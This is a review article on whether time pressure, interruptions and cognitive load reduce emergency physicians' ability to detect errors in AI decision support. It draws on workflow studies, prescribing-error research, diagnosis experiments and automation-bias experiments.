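# Time pressure, cognitive load and the detection of AI errors in emergency medicine

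## Emergency care, AI advice and what it takes to catch an error

Emergency medicine treats people who arrive without an appointment and, mostly, without a diagnosis. Emergency departments have begun to use artificial intelligence (AI) to read scans and electrocardiograms (ECGs, tracings of the heart's electrical activity), estimate risks, suggest diagnoses and draft notes. Much of this software is clinical decision support, which gives a clinician advice, an alert or a risk estimate about a particular patient. The advice is sometimes wrong, and the usual safeguard is the clinician, who has to notice the mistake and set the advice aside while hurried, interrupted and responsible for several other patients. Researchers have only partly tested how much these conditions reduce clinicians' ability to catch errors, and whether expertise protects against this.

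### A shift in the emergency department

An emergency physician rarely finishes with one patient before starting on the next. She examines a man with belly pain, orders blood tests and a scan, and sees two more people while she waits. When the results come back, she has to recall what she was thinking an hour earlier. Each physician takes on roughly one or two new patients an hour. The interview study *How productive emergency physicians work* gives 0.9 to 1.1 for its own participants and cites 1.8 and 1.94 from other hospitals. *Teaching and evaluating multitasking ability in emergency medicine residents* cites older counts of about ten interruptions an hour.

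*Quantifying and Visualizing Emergency Physician Workflow* (Henreid, Ioannides and colleagues, 2026) gives the most detailed recent account of how emergency physicians spend their time. An observer with a tablet followed 20 physicians in one busy urban American department, each for a single day shift, and logged 150 hours of work to the second. The physicians spent a median of 34% of the shift at the computer, 27% with patients, 16% talking with staff and almost 10% on the telephone. No physician stayed at a bedside for longer than about 22 minutes at a stretch. Reading ECGs took a median of 3.8 minutes per shift, which suggests that physicians have little time to question a machine's reading of one. The observations date from 2019, before most current AI tools, and exclude night shifts.

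Emergency physicians are short of information as well as time. Alister Martin, an emergency physician in Boston, says in *The Potential and Peril of Artificial Intelligence in the Emergency Department* (Glauser, 2025) that he has about three minutes with the chart of a patient arriving by ambulance before he must start making decisions. Kerstin de Wit, who works in Canada, described seeing patients in hallways because there are not enough beds, and said that there "we can't always fully examine patients".

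The number of decisions depends on what one counts. Glauser quotes a group of mostly emergency physicians who put it at thousands a day. Appelboom, Groenen and colleagues (2025), in *Experienced cognitive load in the emergency department*, followed 14 internal medicine residents through three Dutch emergency departments and recorded a median of 27 a day. Of the 592 decisions they analysed individually, a quarter were requests for further tests and 17% were prescriptions. Only three were diagnoses in the strict sense. So much of what AI advice could influence is more routine than diagnosis, such as whether to scan, what dose to give or whether the patient can go home.

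### The tools, and who uses them

*Early Insights Among Emergency Medicine Physicians on Artificial Intelligence* (Shy, Baloescu and colleagues, 2025) is the main survey of the specialty. It reports answers from 658 members of the American College of Emergency Physicians, collected between September 2024 and February 2025. About 61% used AI in their clinical work, and 31% used tools that their hospital had not built into its systems. Of this last group, 63% named chatbots such as ChatGPT and 41% named separate ECG-reading software.

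Just over half of respondents (52%) worked in health systems that had built AI into clinical work, but no single kind of hospital tool was widespread. Decision support was reported by 22%, ambient documentation (software that listens to the consultation and drafts the note) by 18%, and AI reading of X-rays and scans by 14%. These percentages exclude people who answered "not applicable"; across the whole sample, the figure for decision support is 19%. Only 26 respondents (4%) reported AI in triage, the sorting of arrivals by urgency. More than half did not know whether their health system used AI to run the department, a category that included triage, and a physician who does not know that AI helped rank her patients would not know to check the ranking for AI errors.

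The percentages are rough because fewer than 2% of the college's members answered, and those with strong views on AI were probably more likely to. They are also becoming outdated. Across all specialties, 81% of American physicians reported using AI in 2026, up from 38% in 2023, according to the American Medical Association's *AI usage among doctors doubles as confidence in technology grows*. That figure includes every kind of use, including paperwork. Dash, Macalalad and colleagues (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence Readiness in Emergency Medicine*, judged that most emergency medicine tools were still in research, pilot or validation, though deployments were accelerating. Two of the tools Glauser describes were still at these stages. One flags patients at risk of a clot in the lung, but no hospital has yet agreed to connect it to live records. The other helps decide which patients with head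 injuries urgently need a neurosurgeon, and was about to enter validation in 12 Ontario hospitals.

Rose and Preiksaitis (2025), in *What Do We Mean When We Say "AI?"*, object to treating AI as one thing, since the word covers chatbots, risk calculators, image classifiers and dashboards. Their objection is especially relevant to error detection, because physicians have to check these tools in different ways. A physician can check a machine's reading of an ECG by looking at the tracing, which is already in front of her. To check a chatbot's answer about a drug, she must open the references. Hashim Kareemi, an emergency physician in Vancouver, recommends doing this with OpenEvidence, a medical search tool that cites its sources. She has no comparably direct way to check a risk score for sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection, and would have to go back through the patient's temperature,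 pulse, blood results and history and form her own estimate.

### Four steps to catching an error

In Doximity's *Why I Open an AI After Difficult Cases*, Chester Shermer, a professor of emergency medicine, recounts catching an error by the decision support tool in a hospital's record system. A 67-year-old man came in with chest pain. His ECG was inconclusive, and a first test for troponin, a protein that damaged heart muscle releases, was negative. The tool rated him low risk and suggested discharge, but Shermer kept him. Four hours later a second troponin test was positive, and the man was found to have a 90% blockage in one of the main arteries of the heart. This is a single case, told by the doctor who was right, in an essay that recommends its publisher's product. It illustrates what a physician has to do to catch such an error, but is no evidence of how often physicians succeed.

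To catch an AI error, the physician has to suspect the output, find independent information, compare the two, and overrule the software if they disagree. Finding and comparing are verification, which means checking a system's output against a source independent of it, such as the chart, the image or a drug reference. Rereading the same tool's summary does not count. The steps can happen in a different order. Shermer overruled the advice on suspicion alone, and the independent information arrived four hours later.

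Most of what can be said about how time pressure or cognitive load affects each step in catching an error is still inference. An issue brief from AHRQ, the US federal agency for research on healthcare quality, found surprisingly little research showing that high cognitive load causes worse diagnosis. The brief does propose a plausible mechanism. Fast, intuitive thinking takes little effort and slow, analytical thinking takes a lot, so an overloaded clinician falls back on intuition and may fail to switch when the case calls for analysis. AHRQ adds that intuition is not always worse than analysis, especially in experienced physicians. It is therefore unclear whether high load makes experts' diagnoses much worse.

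Suspicion is the step in catching an AI error that is most vulnerable to cognitive overload. To doubt a plausible answer, a physician has to notice a detail that conflicts with it. AHRQ puts the capacity of working memory at five to nine pieces of information, of which a person can analyse about four critically. If the conflicting detail is not among those four, the physician will not notice the conflict. In a hypothetical AHRQ example that does not involve AI, an overloaded doctor correctly diagnoses heart failure but misses the patient's pneumonia because she does not notice the new cough and slightly raised temperature.

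Searching for independent information takes minutes, so a shortage of time should directly reduce the number of checks. The nearest data are on scans, none of which was a check on an AI. *Impact of Physician Patient Load on Imaging Use in the Emergency Department* (Martini, Monas and Hodgson, 2026) analysed 287,925 visits to one American department. After adjusting for age, urgency, complaint and time of day, it estimated that physicians ordered CT scans with contrast dye for 21.8% of the first patients of their day and 19.6% of the seventeenth. The rate of CT without contrast, which is quicker and often used to rule out a stroke or a head injury, did not change. The drop is small, some of the missing scans may have been unnecessary, and Martini and colleagues acknowledge that most earlier studies found busier physicians ordering more imaging. At most, the study shows that some physicians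 order fewer of the slower tests as they see more patients in a day.

Comparison can go wrong through anchoring, which means staying too close to whatever estimate or advice came first. A physician who reads "low risk" before she looks at the ECG may see a milder ECG. Researchers can measure the pull of advice when both parties give a number. The weight of advice is the share of the distance from one's first estimate to the advice that one moves:

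weight of advice = (final estimate − first estimate) ÷ (advice − first estimate)

If a doctor first puts the risk of a heart attack at 10%, the software estimates 30% and she settles on 15%, the weight she gave the advice is 5 ÷ 20, or 0.25. A weight of 0 means she ignored the advice, and 1 means she adopted it completely. A high weight is good when the advice is good, so the weight is hard to interpret without knowing which cases the software got wrong.

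Shermer's decision to overrule the advice occupied a bed for at least four hours, and in a full department it is more convenient to follow advice to discharge. Hurry could equally lead physicians to reject advice. Martin compared closing the pop-up warnings in a patient's record to a sword fight, and a physician who dismisses every alert will reject some wrong ones without having detected any error.

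### Kinds of failure

Automation bias is the tendency to accept a system's output instead of searching and judging for oneself. Shermer calls it well documented "under cognitive load", but whether load makes it worse is a separate question that needs its own test.

The bias can produce two kinds of error. A commission error is following wrong advice. Shermer would have made one if he had sent his patient home because the tool suggested it. An omission error is missing a problem because the system did not flag it. Glauser recounts a press investigation of a sepsis algorithm that had learned to treat an antibiotic order as a sign of sepsis, so it sometimes gave no alert until a doctor had already suspected the infection and prescribed antibiotics. Anyone who waited for that alert would have made an omission error. Omission errors are probably harder to catch, because the physician has no advice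 to check.

Negative consultation is a narrower term for when a clinician changes a correct judgement to a wrong one after wrong advice. To count these cases, researchers must record clinicians' judgements before they see the advice. If Shermer had judged the man unsafe to discharge, then read the tool's rating and discharged him, that would have been a negative consultation. If he had read the rating before forming a view, the same discharge would have been only a commission error.

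### Telling time pressure from cognitive load

Time pressure means having less time than a task would normally take, whether because of a countdown or because patients are waiting. Cognitive load is the demand that a task and its surroundings place on working memory and attention. The two usually occur together in an emergency department, but either can occur without the other. A physician working out doses on a quiet night for one patient with failing kidneys and eleven medicines has a heavy cognitive load but no time pressure. If someone shows her a single ECG in a corridor and wants an answer in ten seconds, she is under time pressure, but her cognitive load may be light. Extra time would solve the problem with the ECG but might do little to help with the doses.

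A countdown is the cleanest way to impose time pressure because the experimenter can give everyone the same number of seconds, but it is not much like working with a full waiting room. Patient volume is more realistic but much harder to interpret. Martini and colleagues used each patient's place in the physician's sequence for the day, which does not measure how many patients the physician was managing at once. Physicians also tend to be more tired by their seventeenth patient, so an effect of volume could come from time pressure, cognitive load or fatigue.

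The most common measure of cognitive load is a questionnaire, the NASA Task Load Index (NASA-TLX). People rate a task they have just done for mental demand, physical demand, temporal demand, performance, effort and frustration. *Laparoscopic Versus Robotic Adrenalectomy*, a surgical trial, used a version in which each scale runs from 0 to 100 and a weighted average gives the overall score. Temporal demand is felt time pressure, so the total score combines time pressure and cognitive load, which need to be separated. If a study reports only the total, readers cannot tell which of the two rose.

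Secondary tasks can measure cognitive load without self-report. The participant does two things at once, such as reading an image while listening for a tone, and the researcher looks for a drop in performance on either. Experimenters can also use a secondary task to impose load, so readers have to check which purpose they intended. AHRQ also lists pupil size and heart rate variability, and notes that such measures indicate overall load without separating its components. Time-stamped logs from electronic records show which tasks a clinician did and how long they took, but AHRQ leaves it to future research to establish how closely this tracks cognitive load.

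The time span a rating covers also matters. Appelboom and colleagues asked residents to rate their mental effort on a scale from 1 to 9. The median was 1 for a single decision, 4 for a two-hour stretch and 5.5 for a whole shift. Appelboom and colleagues suggest that load builds up across decisions, but people may instead rate a shift by its worst hour. Either way, an experiment that tests one decision at a time in a quiet room may miss most of the load that a shift produces.

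### Counting the errors that get through

In a hypothetical example, an AI gives advice in 200 cases and is wrong in 20. Physician A rejects 16 of the 20 wrong outputs and 9 of the 180 right ones. Physician B also rejects 16 of the wrong outputs, but rejects 90 of the right ones. Both catch 80% of the errors, but B does so largely by distrusting the AI in general.

Sensitivity is how well a person tells wrong advice from right advice, as distinct from how often she rejects advice of any kind. Signal detection theory, the branch of psychology that deals with such judgements, expresses it as

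d′ = z(share of wrong advice rejected) − z(share of right advice rejected)

where z converts a proportion into standard deviations on a normal curve. For A this comes to about 2.5 and for B to about 0.8.

If physician A is under time pressure and catches only 12 of the 20 wrong outputs, but still rejects 9 right ones, her d′ falls to 1.9 and she has become worse at telling good advice from bad. If she also rejects fewer right outputs, 2 instead of 9, her d′ stays at about 2.5. She then discriminates as well as before but accepts advice more readily. Researchers cannot distinguish these two cases with an experiment that presents only wrong advice. The difference doesn't matter to the patients affected by the errors, because 8 errors get through instead of 4 in both cases.

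The number that gets through is the number of wrong outputs multiplied by the share that the physician misses. A better AI reduces the first figure, but hurry may raise the second:

| Situation (invented numbers, 200 cases) | AI wrong in | Physician catches | Errors let through |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unhurried | 20 | 80% | 4 |
| Hurried | 20 | 60% | 8 |
| Hurried, AI error rate halved | 10 | 60% | 4 |
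| The same, catch rate falls further | 10 | 40% | 6 |
| The same, catch rate falls further still | 10 | 20% | 8 |

If a physician's catch rate for AI errors falls from 80% to 60%, she misses twice as many, and the AI's error rate must halve to make up for it. This works only if the catch rate stays at 60%. It might not, since a physician who sees a wrong output once in 20 cases has less reason to be suspicious than one who sees it once in 10. If her catch rate fell to 20%, as many errors would get past her with the improved AI as with the old one at a 60% catch rate.

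## How interruption and hurry affect emergency physicians without AI

If hurry makes physicians worse at checking an AI, it probably makes them worse at other parts of their work too, and researchers can test for this without AI. Their results conflict. In one Sydney emergency department, physicians made more prescribing errors when interrupted. In experiments on diagnosis, interruptions did no measurable harm, and time pressure worsened diagnosis in some groups of doctors but not others.

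### Prescribing errors in a Sydney department

Westbrook, Raban and colleagues (2018), in *Task errors by emergency physicians are associated with interruptions, multitasking, fatigue*, followed 36 emergency physicians for a total of 120 hours. Two observers shadowed them on day shifts, for up to three hours at a time, and logged every task on a handheld computer. They recorded an interruption when something external, such as a nurse's question, made a physician switch tasks, and multitasking when a physician did two things at once, such as typing while answering. The physicians wrote their prescriptions on paper charts, and a hospital pharmacist who had not seen the observers' logs later checked them for errors. A second pharmacist verified the more serious class of error.

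That class was clinical errors, meaning a wrong drug, dose or strength. One physician prescribed metoclopramide, an anti-sickness drug, to a patient with Parkinson's disease, which the drug can worsen. Another ordered thyroxine in milligrams instead of micrograms. Legal and procedural errors were faults in how the physician wrote the order, such as an unapproved abbreviation or a missing frequency. The 239 orders, written by 28 of the physicians, contained 27 clinical errors and 181 legal or procedural ones. The pharmacists rated 94% of all these errors as insignificant or minor.

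Before the observations, each physician took a test of working memory called the Operation Span Task. A computer repeatedly shows a sum, which the person judges right or wrong, followed by a letter to remember. The score is the number of letters recalled out of 75, and these physicians averaged 41. The test, like prescribing in a busy department, requires a person to hold one thing in mind while working on another. The observers also asked the physicians about their sleep in the previous 24 hours.

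The results are rate ratios. A ratio of 2 means twice as many errors per order, and an interval that includes 1 is compatible with no difference.

| Factor | Clinical errors, rate ratio (95% interval) | Legal and procedural errors, rate ratio (95% interval) |
|---|---|---|
| Interrupted while prescribing | 2.82 (1.23–6.49) | 1.08 (0.77–1.51) |
| Multitasking while prescribing | 1.91 (0.79–4.65) | 1.86 (1.35–2.56) |
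| Below-average sleep | 16.44 (4.84–55.81) | 1.33 (0.76–2.30) |
| Ten more points on the memory test | 0.81 (0.71–0.92) | 0.81 (0.76–0.87) |

Interruptions were associated with more clinical errors, and multitasking with more legal and procedural errors. Westbrook and colleagues suggest that interruptions affect choosing a drug more than writing a standard abbreviation because choosing a drug takes more thought. Multitasking may well affect clinical errors too, since its estimated effect was almost the same for both types of error and only the uncertainty interval was wider for clinical errors. The physicians multitasked for 20% of their prescribing time, compared with under 5% of their time overall. *Emergency department physicians' distribution of time in the fast paced-workflow*, a Norwegian study, also found more multitasking during work with drugs.

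The figures for clinical errors are very imprecise because ten separate estimates were based on only 27 errors. *Measuring the relationship between interruptions, multitasking and prescribing errors*, the protocol by Raban, Walter and colleagues, planned for 360 prescribing tasks, but the observers saw 106. Physicians reported below-average sleep in only 11 sessions, so the sixteenfold increase is evidence that tired doctors made more errors, but not a reliable estimate of how many more. In the same model, the clinical error rate of the most junior doctors was 56 times that of consultants, with an interval from 4 to 761. In a study of Australian nurses that Raban and colleagues cite, each interruption raised the odds of a clinical error in giving drugs by about 13%. That is a different measure, but it suggests that the true effect of interruptions may be much smaller than a tripling.

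An observational study also cannot establish that the interruptions caused the errors. A complicated prescription takes longer to write, which gives people more time to interrupt, and it is easier to get wrong even without interruptions. To address this, the protocol specified an analysis of interruptions per unit of time, but the published analysis recorded only whether any interruption occurred during the task. Westbrook and colleagues adjusted for the patient's age and the doctor's seniority, which would remove part of the problem.

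Westbrook and colleagues reported that workload, measured as the current number of patients per doctor weighted by urgency, had no effect on errors. This is surprising if crowding puts physicians under pressure. However, they kept a factor in their model only if it changed the estimate for interruptions or multitasking by more than 10%, and they published no rate ratio for workload. Crowding therefore does not seem to explain the link between interruptions and errors, but it could still have a moderate effect of its own.

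### Diagnosis at two speeds

Estimates of how often emergency diagnoses are wrong vary. *The influence of task demands and experience on diagnostic accuracy* (Monteiro, 2013) cites studies that put the figure between 0.6% and 12%. *Diagnostic reasoning and cognitive error in emergency medicine* (Pelaccia, Sherbino and colleagues, 2024) gives a figure of up to one in five. Whether more time would prevent these errors depends partly on how physicians reach a diagnosis.

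Fast thinking in diagnosis often means recognising a disease by its similarity to earlier cases. An influential account by the psychologist Daniel Kahneman and others holds that most errors start in this recognition and that slower analysis corrects them. If so, hurry should produce more errors because it leaves less time for correction. Monteiro disputes this, arguing that accuracy depends mainly on knowledge and experience. In her view, physicians who know a disease will often diagnose it correctly and quickly, and extra time will help little without that knowledge.

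Monteiro tested the two accounts on 46 emergency physicians from Hamilton and Seattle and 152 junior residents (doctors in specialist training). Each diagnosed 20 written cases on a computer. Monteiro randomly assigned some participants to a fast condition. They had 30 minutes, saw a running timer and imagined a busy emergency department with a backlog of patients. The others had 45 minutes and instructions to consider all the data.

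She also interrupted every participant in half of the cases. A recorded voice gave a four-digit telephone extension to remember, and then a multiple-choice medical question replaced the case on the screen until the participant answered it correctly. Emergency physicians scored 70% with or without interruptions, and residents scored 43% and 44%. The interruptions added about seven seconds to a case, including four seconds of listening to the message.

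Time pressure made no difference to accuracy either. Monteiro calculated that the experiment could have detected a change of four percentage points, though this probably applies to all 198 participants together and not to the 46 emergency physicians alone. Norman and colleagues had found the same result in an earlier experiment with residents only. ALQahtani (2021) reports in *The Influence of Time Pressure on Diagnostic Accuracy among Medical Residents* that the residents who worked fast took about 30% less time than those who worked slowly, and both groups got 44–45% of the diagnoses right.

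ALQahtani's own experiment gave the opposite result. She recruited 44 senior internal medicine residents from three hospitals in Riyadh and gave them eight written cases, including appendicitis and a tear in the aorta. The control group's instructions did not mention time. The other group imagined a busy emergency room, and after each case saw bars showing the work and time left, with a message such as "Necessary to speed up, much behind schedule". This false feedback was the same however fast the resident worked, and there was no time limit.

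After excluding one extremely slow resident from each group, ALQahtani found that residents under time pressure made 37% more errors than those who were not. In *Factors underlying suboptimal diagnostic performance in physicians under time pressure* (2018), ALQahtani, Rotgans and colleagues found a smaller loss in diagnostic performance among 75 residents.

| Experiment | Participants | Seconds per case, hurried and unhurried | Accuracy, hurried and unhurried |
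|---|---|---|---|
| Monteiro | 46 emergency physicians | 55 and 73 (with residents) | 70% and 71% |
| Monteiro | 152 junior residents | 55 and 73 (with physicians) | 43% and 43% |
| ALQahtani | 42 senior residents | 96 and 152 | 33% and 51% |
| Alqahtani and colleagues | 75 senior residents | 86 and 182 | 44% and 53% |

### Why the experiments disagree

Expertise could explain why Monteiro's emergency physicians were no less accurate when they hurried, since experienced physicians can rely more on recognition. ALQahtani found some support for this among the more experienced half of her residents, where the pressured group did about as well as the control group. But that comparison involved only about 20 people, too few to rule out a substantial loss of accuracy. Expertise also doesn't explain the results for Monteiro's residents. They had less training than the residents in Riyadh, so hurry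 should have affected them more, but their accuracy did not change.

ALQahtani suggests that the cases were too hard for the residents. If a resident does not know the disease, extra time will not help and hurry cannot do much harm. When she looked only at her four hardest cases, the difference between the groups was no longer statistically significant (P = 0.08). This is weak evidence, because halving the number of cases makes a real difference harder to detect. ALQahtani also cites a large study of a certification examination in which further reflection helped most with the more complex cases, which is hard to reconcile with her suggestion. *The Influence of Time Pressure and Case Complexity on Physicians' Diagnostic Performance* (ALQahtani, Rotgans and colleagues, 2016) reports another experiment, which compared simple and complex cases directly. Time pressure had no effect on either.

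ALQahtani combines the two explanations, proposing that time pressure does harm when the case is moderately difficult and the doctor moderately experienced. If so, Monteiro's residents escaped harm because the cases were too hard for them, and Monteiro's emergency physicians escaped it because they were experts. This fits most of the results, but ALQahtani proposed it after seeing them, so it needs to be tested in an experiment that varies both difficulty and experience.

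A better explanation may be how much pressure the doctors felt. The pressured residents in Riyadh could take as long as they liked, and they spent longer on each case than Monteiro's unhurried participants, though the cases were different. Monteiro's fast group had a 30-minute limit, but at 55 seconds a case they needed only about 18 minutes for the diagnoses, so most participants in both experiments had enough time. Monteiro told her participants to work quickly "without sacrificing accuracy", whereas ALQahtani stressed speed six times and accuracy once in her instructions, and her residents repeatedly received feedback that they were falling behind.

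The 2018 experiment partly supports this explanation. Pressured residents rated their stress at 5.8, against 4.7 in the control group, and thought of fewer plausible alternative diagnoses. Alqahtani and colleagues conclude that stress and the shortage of alternatives caused the errors. But they report statistically significant links only from time pressure to stress and to the number of alternatives, not from either of these to accuracy. Lost time alone does not explain the errors well either, since hurry cut the time per case by 53% in this experiment and by 37% in ALQahtani's, yet accuracy fell by half as much.

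If the effect of a countdown depends on how much pressure people feel, it will differ from person to person. *Do nurses reason 'adaptively' in time limited situations* makes this point about its own design, which gave every nurse the same deadline. A nurse who usually works fast may have felt little pressure.

None of this settles what a real shortage of time does, partly because written cases put the history, examination and test results on the screen together. Hurried participants read faster but have the same information as everyone else, while a hurried physician in a department may never obtain it. *How Do Contexts Affect Physicians' Clinical Reasoning?* describes interviews with 21 general practitioners about out-of-hours work. They said that under time pressure they dealt with the immediate problem, stopped collecting information and made sure there was a safety net in case they were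 wrong.

The interruption experiments also didn't require participants to remember to return to an interrupted task, as physicians must in practice. In Monteiro's experiment, the case came back on the screen once participants had answered the multiple-choice question. An earlier observational study by Westbrook found that emergency doctors seemed to cut interrupted tasks short, and delayed or never resumed a significant portion of them, according to the summary in pslhub's *The impact of interruptions on clinical task completion*. This could explain why interruptions were associated with errors in Sydney but did no harm in Monteiro's experiment.

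The content of an interruption may matter too. Monteiro notes that switching between tasks tends not to reduce accuracy if the tasks are hard to confuse, and a telephone extension is hard to confuse with a diagnosis. Westbrook and colleagues cite an experiment in which people diagnosed less well while listening to updates about other patients that they had to remember. Interruptions in an emergency department are often of that kind. Still, most of the experimental evidence supports Monteiro. *Failure to demonstrate effects of interruptions on diagnostic reasoning* reports three more experiments that found no effect on accuracy, the last of them with emergency medicine residents who were also under time pressure. In *Accuracy Screening for ST Elevation Myocardial Infarction in a Task-switching Simulation*, emergency physicians broke off from a medical student's case presentation to look for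 signs of a heart attack on an ECG, and the switch had no detectable effect on how accurately they read it.

### Producing an answer and checking one

Participants in these experiments had to produce a diagnosis, but a physician who already has an answer from an AI can carry on without checking it. If someone interrupts her before she opens the chart to check, nothing will look unfinished afterwards. Interruption may therefore harm verification more than diagnosis. Westbrook and colleagues cite a simulation in which every anaesthetist who responded immediately to an interruption transfused blood without checking it. One experiment with prescribing alerts tested the effect more directly by interrupting people while software advised them.

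Hurry also reduces what people gain from looking things up. In *How searching under time pressure impacts clinical decision making*, participants answered clinical questions first from their own knowledge and then with a medical search system, under one of three levels of time pressure. Searching raised the share of correct answers from 36% to 65% under low pressure, but only from 31% to 41% under high pressure. A physician who checks a drug dose in a hurry may therefore gain much less from it.

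Expert recognition could partly make up for this. A physician who immediately sees a heart attack on an ECG has an independent answer to compare with the machine's. But anchoring could undo this advantage if she reads the machine's answer first. *Cognitive Frame and Time Pressure as Moderators Of Clinical Reasoning* tested whether time pressure and the framing of a case changed which diagnoses emergency physicians considered. The framing affected how likely they were to identify a particular diagnosis, but time pressure did not. An AI's answer might also steer physicians whether or not they are in a hurry, in which case giving them more time would not be enough to prevent the error.

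These findings suggest that hurried experts will still catch many errors visible in what they are already looking at, especially if they look before reading the AI's answer. They will probably miss more of the errors they could find only by opening a chart or a drug reference.

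## Monitoring tasks and wrong prescribing alerts: direct tests of load

The claim that busy people overlook a machine's errors comes mostly from aviation research. In the early 1990s, psychologists found that people who supervised an automated system while doing other tasks often missed its failures. Researchers in Australia later tested whether cognitive load has a similar effect on prescribing. The medical students in their experiment frequently trusted faulty software, but no more often when a case was complex or a second task interrupted them.

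### Missed failures in a flight simulation

*Performance consequences of automation-induced 'complacency'* (Parasuraman, Molloy and Singh, 1993) reports two experiments in which a total of 40 people used a flight simulation on a desktop computer. Complacency here means watching an automated system too little because it usually works. *Adaptive Automation and Human Performance* (Parasuraman, Bahri and colleagues, 1992) gives a fuller account of what appears to be the first experiment. Its 24 participants kept a moving target centred with a joystick and pumped fuel between tanks, while software watched four gauges for faults. Sixteen faults occurred in every ten-minute block. When the software detected a fault, a red light came on and the software corrected it. When the software missed one, a green "OK" light stayed on, and the participant had ten seconds to notice that a pointer had moved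 off centre.

For the first group, the software's reliability never changed. It caught 14 of the 16 faults in every block for half of these people, and 9 of the 16 for the other half. For the second group, it alternated between the two rates. After the fourth block, the second group caught more than 80% of the faults that the software missed. The first group's detection rate stayed low until the software stopped working altogether in the last 20 minutes, and then rose, but not to the second group's level.

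Participants who only watched the gauges detected the software's failures very efficiently, whether or not its reliability changed. This contrast between one task and three is the main evidence that load causes complacency. But load cannot be the whole explanation, because both groups in the first experiment did the same three tasks and one of them monitored well. That group was also no worse at steering or managing fuel, so the people who missed failures probably had attention to spare. They seem to have missed them because they had other work to do while the software's reliability stayed constant.

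The design also made misses likely. Participants were told that the software was not completely reliable and that they had to supervise it, but also that they should focus on steering and fuel, so anyone who neglected the gauges was partly following instructions. With the more reliable software, participants had only two failures to find per block, so a person's detection rate for a block could only be 0%, 50% or 100%. Each fault lasted ten seconds, which put participants under time pressure as well as load.

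In *Complacency and bias in human use of automation*, Parasuraman and Manzey (2010) reviewed the research on complacency and automation bias and explained both in terms of attention. They concluded that complacency occurs when manual tasks compete with the automated one for a person's attention. In the simulation, the target drifts as soon as a participant stops steering, but usually nothing happens if she stops watching the gauges. She could therefore learn to look at the gauges less, and be looking elsewhere when the software fails.

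Attention can also lapse while a person is looking at the right place. In other experiments by Manzey, some people followed wrong advice after opening all the information they needed to reject it, an effect called "looking but not seeing". Parasuraman and Manzey add that complacency affects experts as well as novices and that simple practice does not overcome it. If the same is true in medicine, experience alone will not protect an emergency physician who must divide her attention among several patients.

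Applying the 1993 result to an emergency department still requires caution. The software in the simulation never gave a false alarm, so the only possible errors were omission errors. The closest medical equivalent is a sepsis alert that does not appear. The simulation did not test what people do when software gives them wrong advice and they have unlimited time to check it.

### Prescribing with right, wrong and absent alerts

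Lyell, Magrabi and colleagues (2017), in *Automation bias in electronic prescribing*, tested this on 120 Australian medical students in the last two years of their degree. Each student prescribed for nine invented patients on a simulated hospital system. Every case came with a list of drugs, one of which was dangerous for that patient, and the student had to prescribe all the others. A pharmacist rated the possible harm as significant in three cases, serious in five and potentially lethal in one. Students could identify the dangerous drug using a standard drug reference, which they could open from the prescribing screen.

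The software gave a correct warning about the dangerous drug in three cases. In another three it missed the dangerous drug and falsely warned about a safe one. In the remaining three it was off, and the students knew this. Each set of three contained one simple case, one simple case with an interruption and one complex case. A simple case listed three drugs and three other facts, such as an allergy or a test result, while a complex case listed eight drugs and nine other facts. The interruption appeared while the student was looking at drug information. To continue, she had to find three pieces of information and keep them in mind to calculate a dose.

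Students made an omission error if they prescribed the dangerous drug, and a commission error if they left out a safe drug because of a false warning. The table gives the share of students who made each error. For cases without software, the last two columns show how often students left out the same kind of safe drug when there was no warning.

| Case | Dangerous drug prescribed, software off | Correct alerts | Wrong alerts | Safe drug left out, software off | Wrong alerts |
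|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Simple | 45.8% | 7.5% | 79.2% | 3.3% | 69.2% |
| Simple, interrupted | 54.8% | 8.2% | 79.3% | 6.0% | 59.5% |
| Complex | 48.3% | 9.2% | 75.0% | 12.5% | 64.2% |

Lyell and colleagues measured automation bias as the difference in error rates between cases with wrong alerts and cases with the software off. For omission errors, the difference was 33.3 percentage points in simple cases, 24.5 in interrupted ones and 26.7 in complex ones. For commission errors, it was 65.8, 53.5 and 51.7 points. The abstract's wording makes the commission figures look like the share of students who followed a false warning, but those shares were 69.2%, 59.5% and 64.2%.

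These effects are large, especially since the students had reason to be suspicious. They were told that the alerts were highly accurate but occasionally incorrect, that they should always double-check with the drug reference, and that they should trust the reference if the two disagreed. The software was then wrong in half the cases in which it was on.

The students could, however, tell false alerts from correct ones to some extent. They rejected about 36% of the false alerts and 8% of the correct ones, which corresponds to a sensitivity (d′) of about 1. Sensitivity was close to 1 in simple, interrupted and complex cases, so neither interruption nor complexity noticeably reduced it.

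The experiment probably overstates the harm a missing warning does on its own. Whenever the software failed to warn about the dangerous drug, it also gave a false warning about a safe one. A student who removed the safe drug may have thought she had found the problem and stopped looking. She might have been more alert if the software had given no warning at all.

Averaged over the three kinds of case, correct alerts reduced the share of students who prescribed the dangerous drug by 41 percentage points, and wrong alerts raised it by 29. By that measure, software would have to be wrong in more than about 59% of cases to do more harm than good, so the results do not mean that the students would have been safer without it. The calculation leaves out commission errors and assumes that people check reliable and unreliable software equally carefully. But Lyell and colleagues cite evidence from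 Bailey and Scerbo that people are less able to catch automation's failures when it is more reliable.

### Why interruptions and complexity had no effect

When the alerts were wrong, interrupted students were no more likely to prescribe the dangerous drug, and they followed the false warning slightly less often (59.5% against 69.2%). Students in complex cases made slightly fewer errors of both kinds than those in simple cases. None of these differences was statistically significant. Lyell and colleagues designed the experiment to detect differences of 25 points or more, so it could easily have missed a rise in errors of five or ten points. But there was no sign of such a rise, since three of the four differences went in the opposite direction and the fourth was close to zero.

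When the alerts were wrong, students prescribed the dangerous drug equally often whether or not they were interrupted, so the smaller automation bias in interrupted cases does not mean that interruption protected them. The bias was smaller because interrupted students did worse when the software was off. Without it, 54.8% of them prescribed the dangerous drug, compared with 45.8% of uninterrupted students, although this difference could also be chance.

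The timing of the interruption is a more serious limitation. It appeared only when a student was looking at drug information, and with the software off, 36 of the 120 students never triggered it. Lyell and colleagues excluded such cases from the analysis of interruptions, yet students who looked nothing up were probably among the most likely to miss an error. The experiment therefore tests whether an interruption spoils a check that someone has already begun, but not whether it stops people from starting one.

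Resuming the task was also easy because half-finished prescriptions stayed on the screen and students had plenty of time to work out what they had been doing. Lyell and colleagues suggest that more demanding competing tasks might have had a different effect. Such tasks would be more like the work in the Sydney emergency department where Westbrook and colleagues linked interruptions to prescribing errors.

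The complex cases may not have been much harder than the simple ones. With the software off, students prescribed the dangerous drug in 48.3% of complex cases and 45.8% of simple ones. Complexity hardly affected their own ability to find an error, which may explain why it did not change how they responded to wrong alerts. However, without the software they left out safe drugs more often in complex cases, so the extra information had some effect on their judgement.

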